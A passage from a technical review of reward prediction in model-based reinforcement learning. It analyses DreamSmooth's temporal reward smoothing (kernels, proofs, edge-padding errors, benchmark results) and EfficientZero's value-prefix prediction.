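The bias from averaging on the symlog scale may have kept all three from predicting the true average of RoboDesk's uncertain bonuses. Testing the two-hot loss with the corrected average would show how much of the problem came from this bias.

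### Letting the reward loss train the dynamics

The gradient of the reward loss can stop at the reward model or continue into the latent dynamics, and recent designs differ on this. *HaM-World* (2026) trains its reward model on predicted latent states because its planner uses those states. *MA-WAM* (2026), a planner for teams of agents, trains its reward model on predicted next observations but stops the gradient at those predictions so that the reward loss cannot alter the dynamics.

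Nguyen and Lee train DreamerV3's latent dynamics to predict several steps ahead and apply the reward loss to every predicted state. In random environments, they reduce the loss weight by 10% with each further step because later states are harder to predict. Training on predicted states lets the reward loss shape the dynamics and also trains the reward model on the kind of states found in imagined rollouts.

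Hansen and Wang tested whether reward gradients improve the dynamics. They trained the dynamics of their pretrained world model for another 30,000 steps, once with a reward model attached and once without. They found no significant difference on held-out data from all 200 tasks.

| Measure | Without reward | With reward |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality of rollouts, gain over repeating the last frame (dB) | 3.01 | 3.14 |
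| Sensitivity to actions (error ratio after shuffling them) | 1.67 | 1.62 |

The small size of the reward loss probably doesn't explain this result, because each loss was divided by its own running average size, much as in HarmonyDream. But the experiment is limited evidence about missed rewards. The encoder was frozen, so the reward gradient could not add detail that the latent states had already lost. The experiment also measured images and dynamics, not the accuracy of the predicted rewards, and a model could start tracking a lever that covers 20 pixels without any visible effect on average image quality.

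In Hauri and Zenke's experiment, by contrast, blocking the reward gradient lowered the agent's Crafter score. Their world model was trained from scratch without an image loss, and its encoder could still change, so it could benefit more from the reward. Together, the two experiments suggest that reward gradients matter most while the model is still learning its latent state.

### Which causes these remedies can address

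The right remedy depends on where the information about the reward goes missing.

| Why the model misses the reward | What can help |
|---|---|
| The observation shows the event, but the latent state leaves it out | A higher reward weight, with gradients reaching the encoder |
| The agent has recorded few examples | Oversampling, episode weights or prioritised replay |
| The latent dynamics lose the event during a rollout | Training the reward model on predicted states and letting its gradient reach the dynamics |
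| The reward model is too small | A larger one, though this made no difference on RoboDesk |
| The agent has never reached the reward | None of these; it needs better exploration or demonstrations |
| No observation shows the event, or chance decides | None of these |

The last row holds because a weight multiplies every prediction's squared error by the same factor. The best prediction is still the average reward for that latent state, which is 0.2 per step in the five-step window. Replaying the episode more often repeats its four unrewarded steps as well as the rewarded one, and a larger network still receives the same input. Putting more emphasis on a loss that cannot fall any further may even lead the model to memorise incidental details of the few rewarded frames.

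A developer might instead weight only the rewarded steps. A weight of 4 on those steps raises the best prediction at each step of the five-step window from 0.2 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. This makes the reward easy to see on a plot, but the predictions add up to 2.5 rewards over the window, while the environment gives only one.

Crafter's once-only rewards are a borderline case. The agent saw itself collect wood earlier in the episode, so a stronger reward loss could in principle train its memory to keep that information. But Dreamer agents train on short sequences, 50 steps long in Ma and colleagues' DreamerV2 runs. If the agent first collected wood 200 steps ago, the gradient from a wrong reward prediction can't reach the step where the memory should have stored this, however large the weight.

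## Smoothing the reward over time: the method

If no observation shows which step earns the reward, a reward model can't learn the exact step, however it is trained. Lee and colleagues' method, DreamSmooth, makes the task easier by spreading each recorded reward over neighbouring steps, so the model only has to learn roughly when the reward occurs.

### The algorithm and its kernels

DreamSmooth adds one operation to an existing agent:

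1. The agent plays an episode to the end and records the rewards $r_0, \dots, r_T$.
2. A filter replaces each reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it.
3. The agent stores the observations, the actions and the filtered rewards in its replay buffer, the collection of past experience it trains on. It does not keep the original rewards there.
4. The world model, critic and policy train as before.

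The filter computes

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_i f_i = 1.$$

The weights $f_i$ are called the kernel, and Lee and colleagues tried three. The Gaussian kernel has weights proportional to $e^{-i^2/2\sigma^2}$, with $\sigma = 3$ steps in all their experiments. They compute it with SciPy's *gaussian_filter1d*, which by default cuts the kernel off at four standard deviations, so each reward spreads over 25 steps. The uniform kernel gives equal weight to nine steps, four on either side of the current one. The third kernel, an exponential moving average (EMA), uses only current and past rewards, with a parameter $\alpha$ of 0.3 or 0.33 depending on the task.

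The paper defines the EMA in two incompatible ways. Its formula gives the current reward a weight of $\alpha$ and multiplies the weight by $1-\alpha$ for each step further back (the printed exponent has the wrong sign, which would make older rewards count more). But the line of code printed below it computes

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\,\tilde r_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,r_t,$$

which gives the current reward a weight of $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the current reward gets 30% of the weight under the formula and 70% under the code. The table applies each kernel to a single reward of 300, the size of the bonus in RoboDesk.

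| Steps after the event | Gaussian, σ = 3 | Uniform, 9 steps | EMA, formula | EMA, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 16 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 32 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 40 | 33 | 90 | 210 |
| 2 | 32 | 33 | 44 | 19 |
| 4 | 16 | 33 | 22 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

A kernel that uses only past rewards delays the reward, because the smoothed reward at each step after an event includes part of that event's reward. The two symmetric kernels place about 43% of the reward before the event.

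Smoothing also affects every other part of the agent that learns from recorded rewards, such as TD-MPC's critic. Using smoothed rewards for the reward model but the original ones for the critic can count a reward twice. If the rewarded event comes just after the end of a plan, the reward model has already predicted up to 43% of the bonus within the plan, and the critic then adds the full bonus. The original rewards are still the right measure of the agent's performance.

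### Why a smoothed reward is easier to predict

Lee and colleagues designed smoothing to lower the cost of predicting a reward at the wrong step, which otherwise has twice the squared error of predicting none. With Gaussian smoothing, the target and the mistimed prediction are two overlapping humps, which differ only a little. If the prediction is $d$ steps off, its squared error relative to predicting nothing is

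$$2\left(1 - e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}\right).$$

At $\sigma = 3$, predicting a reward one step early or late produces 5.5% of the loss from predicting no reward. The two losses are equal when the timing error $d$ reaches $1.67\sigma$, or five steps. Lee and colleagues don't report these figures, which follow from the kernels.

| Timing error | No smoothing | Gaussian | Uniform | EMA, formula | EMA, code |
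|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 200% | 5% | 22% | 60% | 140% |
| 2 steps | 200% | 21% | 44% | 102% | 182% |
| 3 steps | 200% | 44% | 67% | 131% | 195% |
| 4 steps | 200% | 72% | 89% | 152% | 198% |
| 5 steps | 200% | 100% | 111% | 166% | 200% |

Under the EMA formula, predicting a reward one step off is still better than predicting none, but under the code it is worse. If the experiments used that code with $\alpha = 0.3$, tolerance for bad timing would explain little of any benefit from the EMA.

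This comparison leaves out models that spread their prediction over the possible steps. In the five-step window, spreading the prediction lowers the expected squared error by 20% without smoothing and by 90% with a Gaussian, provided the model can infer where each step lies relative to the window. If the reward is equally likely on any of 50 steps, spreading the prediction lowers the error by 2% without smoothing and by 20% with it.

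These gains are relative. Smoothing also shrinks the target, so the squared values of the Gaussian hump add up to only 9% of the original squared reward. Under plain squared error, the hedging model therefore gains less in absolute terms than it did before smoothing, although it now has 25 nonzero examples to learn from instead of one.

Compressing the rewards with symlog changes this for large rewards. On the symlog scale, a model that predicts zero for a single reward of 300 has a squared error of 33. If the reward is smoothed and the model predicts zero at every step, the squared errors add up to 125, almost four times as much. For a Crafter reward of 1, smoothing reduces the total squared error from 0.48 to 0.08, because symlog barely compresses small rewards.

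Smoothing also reduces the symlog averaging bias of the January 2023 version of DreamerV3. For a bonus of 300 in the five-step window, Gaussian smoothing raises the total of that agent's best predictions from about 11 to about 274, because it brings the possible targets at each step much closer together. Part of DreamSmooth's benefit for the 2023 agent may come from reducing this bias. If so, smoothing should help less in the 2025 version, which averages correctly. Running both versions with and without smoothing would test this.

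### What the proofs show

Lee and colleagues give two proofs that moving rewards in time does not change which policy is best. Both proofs treat the whole history as part of the state and build the discount into the filter. To keep a reward's discounted value the same, the filter multiplies it by $\gamma^{-k}$ if it moves $k$ steps later and by $\gamma^k$ if it moves $k$ steps earlier.

The first proof covers kernels that use only current and past rewards. It shows that this kind of smoothing is potential-based shaping, which adds to each reward the discounted change in a function $\Phi$ of the state. A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell says that such additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. If $g_j$ is the weight on the reward from $j$ steps ago, the function in the proof simplifies to

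$$\Phi_t = -\sum_{k=1}^{L} \gamma^{-k}\, r_{t-k} \sum_{j=k}^{L} g_j, \qquad \tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t.$$

$\Phi_t$ is the negative of the part of recent rewards that the agent has not yet received. For example, suppose the filter splits a reward of 300 into two halves, one given at the event and one on the next step. Ignoring discounting, $\Phi$ drops from 0 to −150 at the event, so the agent receives 300 − 150 = 150. On the next step, $\Phi$ returns to 0 and the agent receives the other 150.

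The history matters because the state just after the event must show that half of the reward is still to come. DreamerV3's recurrent memory can in principle track this. MBPO has no memory, so it can predict the remaining reward only if the current state shows that the event has just happened. The proof therefore guarantees that the smoothed target is harmless, but not that the agent can predict it.

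The second proof also covers kernels that use future rewards, such as the Gaussian. The reasoning is that smoothing does not change any trajectory's discounted return, so it cannot change the best policy. This is correct except for errors at the two ends of an episode.

But even when smoothing leaves the returns of recorded trajectories unchanged, the reward model can still give the wrong returns for new ones. With a Gaussian kernel, the target one step before the block touches the bin is 38 if the contact follows and 0 if the robot turns back. The reward model's input doesn't include what happens next, so it learns the average over the recorded episodes, which depends on the policy that collected them. If the robot nearly always went on to touch the bin, the prediction is close to 38.

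A new policy could exploit this by keeping the robot next to the bin. Over a 15-step imagined rollout, the predicted rewards would add up to about 566, although the environment would give none of the 300. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the first proof does not cover future rewards, because they depend on the policy. They rely on the reward model to adapt as the policy changes, but adapting requires new experience, which Dreamer 4 does not collect.

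### Where the code departs from the proofs

The code in the appendix of Lee and colleagues' paper leaves out the discount factors, but this makes little difference. At a discount of 0.997, the Gaussian kernel raises the discounted value by only 0.004%, because it moves as much reward earlier as later. The EMA only delays rewards, so it lowers their discounted value by 0.7% under the formula and 0.13% under the code.

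The ends of episodes matter much more. Near the last step, a symmetric kernel needs rewards from after the episode ends, and the code uses SciPy's "nearest" mode, which fills the gap with copies of the last reward. The filter therefore treats a reward on the final step as if it kept recurring after the end. A reward just before the final step is not copied, and the part of it that smoothing spreads past the end is lost.

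The table gives the share of a reward that remains after smoothing, which should be 1. The figures follow from the kernels and the padding rule.

| Position of the reward | Gaussian | Uniform | EMA, formula | EMA, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final step | 1.75 | 1.67 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 step before | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 2 steps before | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 3 steps before | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
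| 5 steps before | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The second proof has the same error, because its formula also repeats the last reward, but the next line assumes that every reward has a total weight of 1. In an episode with a fixed time limit, an agent could raise its smoothed return by waiting until the final step to collect a bonus, which would then be worth 525 instead of 300, so the optimal policy can change. The first proof fails at the end of an episode for a different reason. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy in episodes of limited length only if $\Phi$ is zero at the end, and here the agent may not yet have received all of a recent reward.

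A smoothing kernel whose weights sum to 1 is guaranteed to preserve the sum of rewards only when the whole kernel fits inside the episode. Whether it preserves the optimal policy also depends on how the discount is handled. *SLOPE* (2026), which compares DreamSmooth with its own method for shaping rewards, says that normalising the kernel preserves both the sum and the policy, but this doesn't hold in every case.

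Episodes in RoboDesk have a fixed length, so few bonuses are likely to fall on the last step. The problem is greater in tasks that end as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, because the most important reward then always comes at the end. For the Gaussian and uniform kernels, a developer can fix it by using SciPy's default mode, "reflect", which mirrors the episode at its end. Any part of a reward that would fall outside the episode then comes back inside, and a symmetric kernel keeps the total reward exactly the same. With the coded EMA, dividing the last smoothed reward by $1-\alpha$ adds back all the reward that had yet to arrive when the episode ended.

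### Choosing the width

The kernel should be about as wide as the uncertainty about timing. A Gaussian with $\sigma = 3$ suits an event whose timing the model can predict to within two or three steps. If the event could happen at any of 50 steps, $\sigma$ must be about 30 for the best prediction to remove 90% of the squared error. A bonus of 300 then peaks at 4, which is no larger than RoboDesk's ordinary rewards, and spreads over 241 of the 300 agent steps in an episode. Wide kernels also blend rewards that are close together, and they require the reward model to predict events that may depend on actions the agent has not yet taken.

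The width $\sigma$ is measured in the agent's steps, so the same setting can cover different amounts of time. A $\sigma$ of 3 corresponds to 24 simulator steps in RoboDesk, where the simulator repeats each action eight times, but only three in Crafter. A developer can estimate a suitable width by shifting the predicted rewards for held-out episodes until they line up with the true ones and measuring the typical shift. If the model misses the events entirely, people can mark when they think each event happens in a few recordings, and the spread of their answers gives a rough starting point.

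A wider kernel does not help if the agent never finds the reward, because smoothing a row of zeros leaves only zeros. *SLOPE* smoothed rewards with a Gaussian ($\sigma = 8$) on simulated robot tasks and found that this did not overcome the lack of rewards in hard tasks, such as picking an object out of a hole.

### Choosing the direction

A past-only kernel helps when the evidence arrives after the event. In the five-step window where the lamp lights up one step after the contact, the best prediction without smoothing still has 54% of the squared error of always predicting zero. If the kernel spreads the reward evenly over the contact step and the next four, only the first fifth arrives before the lamp lights up. The model can predict the other four fifths exactly if it remembers when the lamp came on, and the error falls to 11%.

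A past-only kernel also avoids rewarding the agent merely for being close to an event. Lee and colleagues found that kernels using future rewards produced more false rewards in Crafter. But a past-only kernel can't guide the agent towards the event, and in imagined rollouts the latent dynamics have to preserve information about the event until the whole reward has been given.

A kernel that uses only future rewards can make sense when success ends the episode, since there are no later steps to receive the reward. *DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a controller for robot hands. It spreads a reward of 1 for success backwards over the last 48 steps, using half a Gaussian with $\sigma = 16$. It then rescales the weights in each episode to add up to 1, which avoids the padding problem even in short episodes. At the paper's discount of 0.99, moving the reward earlier raises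 its discounted value by about 14%, but equally for every successful episode longer than the window.

When the robot receives reward before it succeeds, the value the critic should predict falls as the robot nears success, because less reward is still to come. With the published settings, the correct value is 0.78 at 30 steps before success, 0.44 at 10 steps before and 0 at success. A planner must therefore add the rewards predicted along the way to the value of the final state. In one test on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, Liu and colleagues instead ranked plans of 16 actions only by the value of the state each would reach. Near the goal, this could favour a slower plan over one that succeeds. The planner still raised the average success rate from 88.1% to 90.2%, perhaps because most of its choices came earlier in the task.

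Liu and colleagues also tested whether smoothing helps the reward model recognise success. They used the same 400 recorded episodes, 266 of them successful, to test two models, one trained on smoothed rewards and the other on success labels of 0 or 1. The model trained on smoothed rewards detected more of the successes on all eight tasks. They caution that the two models also differed in initialisation and other training settings, and that the test did not count false rewards.

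The detection rule was also lenient on timing. It required the predicted reward to exceed half the target at the moment of success, a threshold of only 0.024 with this kernel. The targets are already above that 18 steps earlier, so a model could pass even if it could not tell success from a state 18 steps before it.

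## Smoothing the reward over time: the benchmark results

Lee and colleagues tested DreamSmooth on four tasks with sparse rewards, mainly with the January 2023 version of DreamerV3. They also ran it on two common benchmarks to check that smoothing does no harm where reward prediction is already good enough. They compared the Gaussian, uniform and EMA kernels with unsmoothed rewards, using three random seeds for each.

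### Results with DreamerV3

RoboDesk and Hand are modified versions of existing tasks. Besides the bonuses of 300, both have a dense reward that guides the agent at every step. The benchmarks were the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of movement tasks for simulated bodies, and games from Atari 100K.

| Task | Main sparse reward | Effect of smoothing on performance |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDesk | 300 for each completed job | Clear gain |
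| Hand | 300 for each target orientation | Clear gain |
| Earthmoving | Dumping rocks into the truck | Clear gain |
| Crafter | 1 for the first unlock of each achievement | Lower score with the Gaussian and uniform kernels |
| DeepMind Control | Mostly none, since rewards are dense | No loss |
| Atari 100K | Points scored in the game | No loss |

Lee and colleagues report their largest gain on RoboDesk, where the task completion rate was up to three times as high as with plain DreamerV3.

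The results on the common benchmarks are reassuring but provide little evidence about whether smoothing helps. Smoothing leaves a constant reward unchanged and barely alters one that changes slowly, so most DeepMind Control tasks are almost the same for the agent with or without it.

Performance also varied little across the kernel widths that Lee and colleagues tried, so a developer can start with a standard deviation of three steps and probably need not tune it. This result is slightly surprising if smoothing works only by tolerating bad timing, because a kernel much narrower than the uncertainty in timing should then help much less. Either all the widths were adequate for these tasks, or part of the benefit has another source.

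### TD-MPC and MBPO on the Hand task

Smoothing also helped two agents that use predicted rewards in different ways. Lee and colleagues report that TD-MPC could solve the Hand task only with smoothing, and that MBPO, which they trained with demonstrations, also improved on the task.

TD-MPC and MBPO don't have the symlog averaging bias of the 2023 version of DreamerV3, so smoothing must do more than compensate for that bias. It is still unclear how much of DreamerV3's gain came from compensating for it, because nobody appears to have repeated the RoboDesk experiment with the corrected 2025 version.

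The TD-MPC runs also come closest to testing whether rewards are missed because the observations hide the event. Lee and colleagues ran Hand both with camera images and with state observations, which describe the hand and the block in numbers. The numbers should make it much easier to tell when the block reaches its target. If smoothing also helps with state observations, events hidden from the camera can't be the only cause of missed rewards.

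Another possible cause is that the reward changes abruptly. When it jumps by 300 between nearly identical states, a small error in the latent state can cause a large error in the predicted reward. Smoothing with a Gaussian kernel of three steps limits the change in the bonus to about 8 between neighbouring steps, so the same latent error affects the prediction much less. This would help even an agent that observes the full state.

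### Better predictions but lower scores in Crafter

In Crafter, Lee and colleagues measured how often the reward model predicted the reward for each of 19 achievements. Smoothing improved the rate for 15 of them. If smoothing had no effect and the achievements were independent, there would be about a 1% chance of 15 or more improving. But the agent's score fell with both the Gaussian and the uniform kernel.

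Part of the improvement may come from an easier test. After Gaussian smoothing, even a perfect model predicts only 0.13 on the step when the player unlocks an achievement. The rule that a prediction must exceed half the reward therefore makes sense only if "reward" refers to the smoothed reward.

In the five-step window, the best prediction without smoothing always counts as a miss. With smoothing, the best prediction on the rewarded step is 75–90% of the smoothed target, so it always counts as a hit. Smoothing adds no information about timing to the latent state, but it makes the prediction more useful to a planner that needs the reward's approximate timing.

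Smoothing should help much less with Crafter's rule that each achievement earns a reward only the first time in an episode. If the latent state holds no record of earlier achievements, and the agent repeats an achievement at widely spaced times, the model predicts the same fraction of the reward each time, whichever smoothing kernel is used.

#### The false-reward explanation

Lee and colleagues suggest that false rewards caused the lower scores, since the Gaussian and uniform kernels both use future rewards. When they compared kernels that use only past rewards with kernels that use only future ones, the latter produced more false rewards.

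Rewards predicted before the event could mislead the policy here, as they could in the block task. In an imagined rollout, a player who only stands next to a tree could collect more predicted reward than the wood is worth.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. For one thing, a model trained with future rewards should predict some reward before the event. If the count compares predictions with the original rewards, it includes these early predictions as false rewards even when the event follows. Early predictions distort the return only when no event follows.

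The EMA is also a poor control for the other two kernels because it differs from them in more than direction. If the experiments used the printed code, an agent trained with the EMA may avoid the problems of smoothing only because its rewards are smoothed so little. Comparing past-only and future-only kernels is more informative, if they are equally wide.

Nor does a higher number of false rewards show that they lowered the score. The Crafter score is unusually sensitive to rare achievements. Hafner defines it as

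$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1,$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the player unlocks achievement $i$. If the success rate for one achievement falls from 1% to 0, the score drops by as much as if another fell from 90% to 44.5%. At a score of 14.5, either change costs about half a point. Smoothing could therefore lower the score by making the agent explore slightly less, even if the agent earned almost as much reward as before. False rewards near familiar objects might cause this, but so might a better prediction of common rewards, which would give the agent less reason to try anything else.

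Giving the agent the hidden achievement counts would help distinguish two kinds of false reward. If smoothing then no longer lowered the score, the false rewards probably came from repeating earlier achievements. If it still did, they more likely came from predicting rewards before the event.

### Smoothing when success is the only reward

In RoboDesk and Hand, the dense reward helps the agent reach events that earn a bonus. *SLOPE* also tests smoothing on tasks from Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark, where the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Smoothing gave no significant gain there.

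The base agent, MoDem, first trains a policy to imitate a few demonstrations, then uses that policy to collect data for the world model, and only then starts to plan and learn from its own experience. *SLOPE* rebuilt MoDem on top of TD-MPC2, with five demonstrations for each Meta-World task, and smoothed the rewards with a Gaussian kernel (standard deviation of eight steps) before storing them.

*SLOPE* attributes the result to the scarcity of successes, since smoothing spreads out the reward for a success but doesn't make successes more common. The paper's other evidence fits this explanation. TD-MPC2 without demonstrations failed on every fully sparse task, so the agent clearly had serious trouble reaching the reward, which it must do before predicting the reward can matter. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, plotted episodes in which the agent completed a task but the reward model did not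 predict the reward.

MoDem also already compensates for rare successes by drawing half of its training data from a buffer of demonstrations. If the reward model missed successes because they were rare, the demonstrations may have solved much of the problem before the researchers added smoothing.

The smoothed reward could also do little to guide the planner. The planner looks only three steps ahead, and with a kernel this wide the reward changes by at most 0.004 from one step to the next. A plan that brings the robot one step closer to success therefore gains at most about 0.011 in predicted rewards. Beyond those three steps, the planner relies on the critic, and spreading out a reward of 1 hardly changes the total that the critic should predict.

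The size of the reward may matter as well. Smoothing helped in RoboDesk and Hand, where each bonus is 300, but not in Crafter and the sparse Meta-World tasks, where the reward is 1. With a small reward, there is little symlog bias to remove and no large jump in the prediction. These tasks differ in many other ways, but it would be easy to test whether reward size changes the benefit of smoothing by rerunning RoboDesk with bonuses of 1, 30 and 300 and scaling the dense reward by the same factor.

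The Meta-World result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier gains. The experiment is also a limited test of DreamSmooth, because it tries only one smoothing width and compares success rates without measuring whether the reward model's predictions improved. The kernel spans 65 steps in a 100-step episode, so part of it extends past the end of the episode whenever success comes in the last third. With only five runs per task, the experiment could also miss a moderate gain.

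### Later uses of smoothing

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the RoboDesk, Hand or Earthmoving experiments. Other researchers have used or adapted the method, but mostly as part of a larger system.

In *RMIO*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Gaussian smoothing to the rewards of teams of agents in the video game StarCraft II and in simulated robots whose joints are controlled by separate agents. On one StarCraft map, the reward model's loss with smoothing was about a tenth of its loss without it. They conclude that smoothing improves reward modelling.

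This comparison is misleading because the two models predict different targets. If a single isolated reward is smoothed with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of three steps, the squared error of a model that always predicts zero also falls to about a tenth. Rewards in StarCraft are less isolated, so smoothing alone would probably reduce the error less there. A fair comparison would measure how much of the original reward each model recovers around an event.

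RMIO performed well in the game. On one map where three units face five, it won 95% of its test battles, while two earlier model-based methods each won 65%. But Shi and colleagues also added a second replay buffer and gave the policy a memory, so these win rates don't show how much smoothing contributed.

Their formula also pads the end of an episode the same way the DreamSmooth code does. This padding inflates a reward on the final step. If winning a battle earns a reward on that step, smoothing increases the value of winning relative to everything else, which could raise the win rate even if the reward model were no more accurate.

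#### Smoothing over similar states

A reward model can also smooth its predictions across similar states instead of neighbouring steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes*, cite DreamSmooth as an inspiration for this. They take a state with a high predicted reward, change it slightly, and add a loss that pulls the predicted rewards of the original and changed states together. They aim to make the agent explore around the best states it knows.

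They tested the method on six tasks in which the agent chooses an action, such as kicking a ball, and its continuous settings, such as where to aim. They compared no smoothing, smoothing from the start, and smoothing only after training had become stable, using four seeds per task. The table gives the average return at the end of training.

| Task | No smoothing | From the start | Only later |
|---|---|---|---|
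| Platform | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Goal | 30.07 | 28.23 | 32.21 |
| Catch point | 8.12 | −10.29 | 8.49 |
| Hard move, 4 actuators | 5.61 | −12.87 | 6.13 |
| Hard move, 6 actuators | 6.87 | −34.91 | 6.97 |
| Hard move, 8 actuators | 6.43 | −36.28 | 6.22 |

Late smoothing gave a higher average on five tasks, but each gain was smaller than the standard deviation across the unsmoothed runs. The harm from early smoothing is much clearer, at least on the last four tasks. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model is still inaccurate at that stage, so the agent can receive predicted rewards for wrong actions.

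DreamSmooth smooths recorded rewards instead of the model's own early guesses, so it doesn't have quite the same problem. But in both methods, the model can learn to predict a reward in situations that are close to a rewarded one but earn nothing from the environment. The result therefore makes the false-reward explanation for Crafter somewhat more plausible.

Starting DreamSmooth late as well, or narrowing its kernel during training, may require some care. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025), which is about learning to fly drones, reports that changing the reward function during training can be counterproductive, because the world model has to unlearn the old rewards. Its solution is to learn two reward terms from the start and apply the second, which encourages smoother actions, only when the agent is proficient. (The paper calls this second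 term "reward smoothing", but it does not spread rewards over time.)

A developer could do something similar with DreamSmooth by training one reward model on the original rewards and another on the smoothed ones, then changing which one the policy uses. The replay buffer would have to store both kinds of reward.

### Seeds, tasks and missing controls

Three seeds per method are too few to judge any single task with much confidence. Even if all three smoothed runs beat all three unsmoothed ones, a two-sided rank test gives a p-value of 10%. With five runs each, the same separation would give 0.8%. The results are stronger taken together, because smoothing helped on three robot tasks and in three different algorithms, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

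The choice of tasks limits how far the results generalise. Lee and colleagues wanted to study a failure of reward prediction, so they reasonably chose long tasks with large bonuses in which the failure occurs. But they modified RoboDesk and Hand themselves, and both modified tasks combine a dense reward with the same bonus of 300. The gains show that smoothing can fix a serious problem in such tasks, but not how common the problem is in other sparse-reward tasks.

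The experiments also don't isolate partial observability and randomness, the causes that Lee and colleagues emphasise. The tasks differ in images, physics, reward sizes and length all at once. Even the two versions of Hand differ in the agent's whole input, not just in whether it can see the rewarded event.

It would be fairly simple to vary one cause at a time in RoboDesk:

- **Observability.** Add a lamp to the camera image that lights up when the robot completes a job. If the main problem is that the image hides the event, the lamp should improve the unsmoothed agent and leave smoothing with much less to do.
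- **Randomness.** Delay each bonus by a random number of steps, with nothing in the image to show the delay, and increase the range from zero to ten or twenty. If smoothing works by tolerating uncertain timing, its advantage should first grow with the range, and wider kernels should become better than narrow ones.

An experiment with the lamp would need a control, because the lamp also gives the policy useful information about which job to do next. One option is to show the lamp only to the reward model during training, but the reward model would then have no lamp to read in imagined rollouts. A simpler option is to show both agents the current job at all times, and add a brief flash when a job is completed for only one of them.

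## Predicting summed rewards, and losses for stochastic environments

Smoothing makes a reward's timing less precise, but the reward model still has to predict a number for each step. EfficientZero, an agent that Ye and colleagues built on MuZero in 2021, predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead.

Their example is Pong, with the ball heading past a paddle that isn't moving. Anyone watching can see that the player will lose the point, but not on exactly which frame. The agent doesn't need to know the exact frame to choose an action.

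### The value prefix

After simulating $k$ steps, the search estimates an action's value as

$$Q(s_t, a) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\, \hat r_{t+i} + \gamma^k\, v(s_{t+k}).$$

Ye and colleagues call the sum of rewards the value prefix, because it comes before the critic's value. EfficientZero predicts this sum with an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, whereas MuZero adds up separate reward predictions. The LSTM takes the predicted latent states in order and outputs the total reward so far after each one. During training, the agent rolls its latent dynamics forward for five steps from a recorded position and compares the LSTM's output with the recorded total after every step, so each sequence provides five training targets.

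The search can look further ahead than five steps, but the LSTM has never trained on longer sequences. EfficientZero therefore clears the LSTM's memory every five steps and starts a new total. To get the summed reward from an action partway along a path to the end, the search can subtract the total before that action from the total at the end.

For example, suppose the player will lose a point on step 3, 4 or 5, and the latent states don't indicate which. In this episode, the loss occurs on step 4. The table omits discounting.

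| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Best prediction for the step | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Actual total so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Best prediction of the total | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |

The per-step predictions are wrong on each of the last three steps, but the predicted total after step 5 is exactly right. A simulation that stops at step 3 or 4 gets only part of the lost point from the prefix, so the critic has to supply the rest.

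The three per-step predictions also add up to −1, so an ideal per-step model with the same information would do just as well. The value prefix can still help when data are limited. Over the three uncertain steps, a per-step model can't get its expected squared error below 0.67. It can only get a lower error on the training data by memorising incidental details of the frames. Its errors in new situations then add up, and if the three predictions have independent errors of about 0.2 each, their sum is typically off by 0.35. The total after step 5 is always −1 here, so the LSTM can learn it exactly, and the search uses one prediction instead of adding three.

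The LSTM may also have more information, because it reads the whole sequence of predicted states, while MuZero's reward model reads only one. If the state for step 3 shows the ball passing the paddle, the LSTM can retain this information even if later states no longer show it.

Predicting the total can also avoid the bias from averaging an uncertain reward on a compressed scale. If a bonus of 300 is certain to arrive within the next five steps but its exact timing is uncertain, the total is still known, so the model can predict 300 on either the raw or the compressed scale. This would matter more in tasks with large bonuses, such as RoboDesk, than in Atari, where EfficientZero clips rewards.

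### How much the value prefix helped

Ye and colleagues removed each of their three main changes to MuZero in turn and tested the agent on the 26 games of Atari 100K. On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
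| Without the correction of old value targets | 1.475 | 0.836 |

The consistency loss, which trains each predicted latent state to match the encoder's state for the next observation, made the largest difference, but removing the value prefix still halved the median score. Without the value prefix, scores fell in 20 games, rose in five and stayed the same in Freeway. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

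The reason for the gain is less clear. Ye and colleagues' scores for Pong and Qbert don't fit their explanation, which is that the value prefix matters in games with sparse rewards, such as Pong, and that state aliasing does less harm in games with dense rewards, such as Qbert. Without the value prefix, the Pong score fell from 20.1 to 16.8, or by 0.09 on the human scale, while the Qbert score fell from 13,782 to 6,360, or by 0.56. More than 60% of the drop in the mean comes from Demon Attack, Asterix and Road Runner, where players score often.

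Scores for single games also vary a lot between experiments. The full agent scored 25,558 in Asterix in the main comparison but 6,219 in a later ablation in the same paper, below the 7,330 scored by the version without the value prefix. Slightly shorter training may explain part of the drop from 25,558.

Removing the value prefix probably also removed the LSTM, so some of the gain could come from the network's memory rather than from predicting sums. An LSTM that predicts each reward separately would be a useful control.

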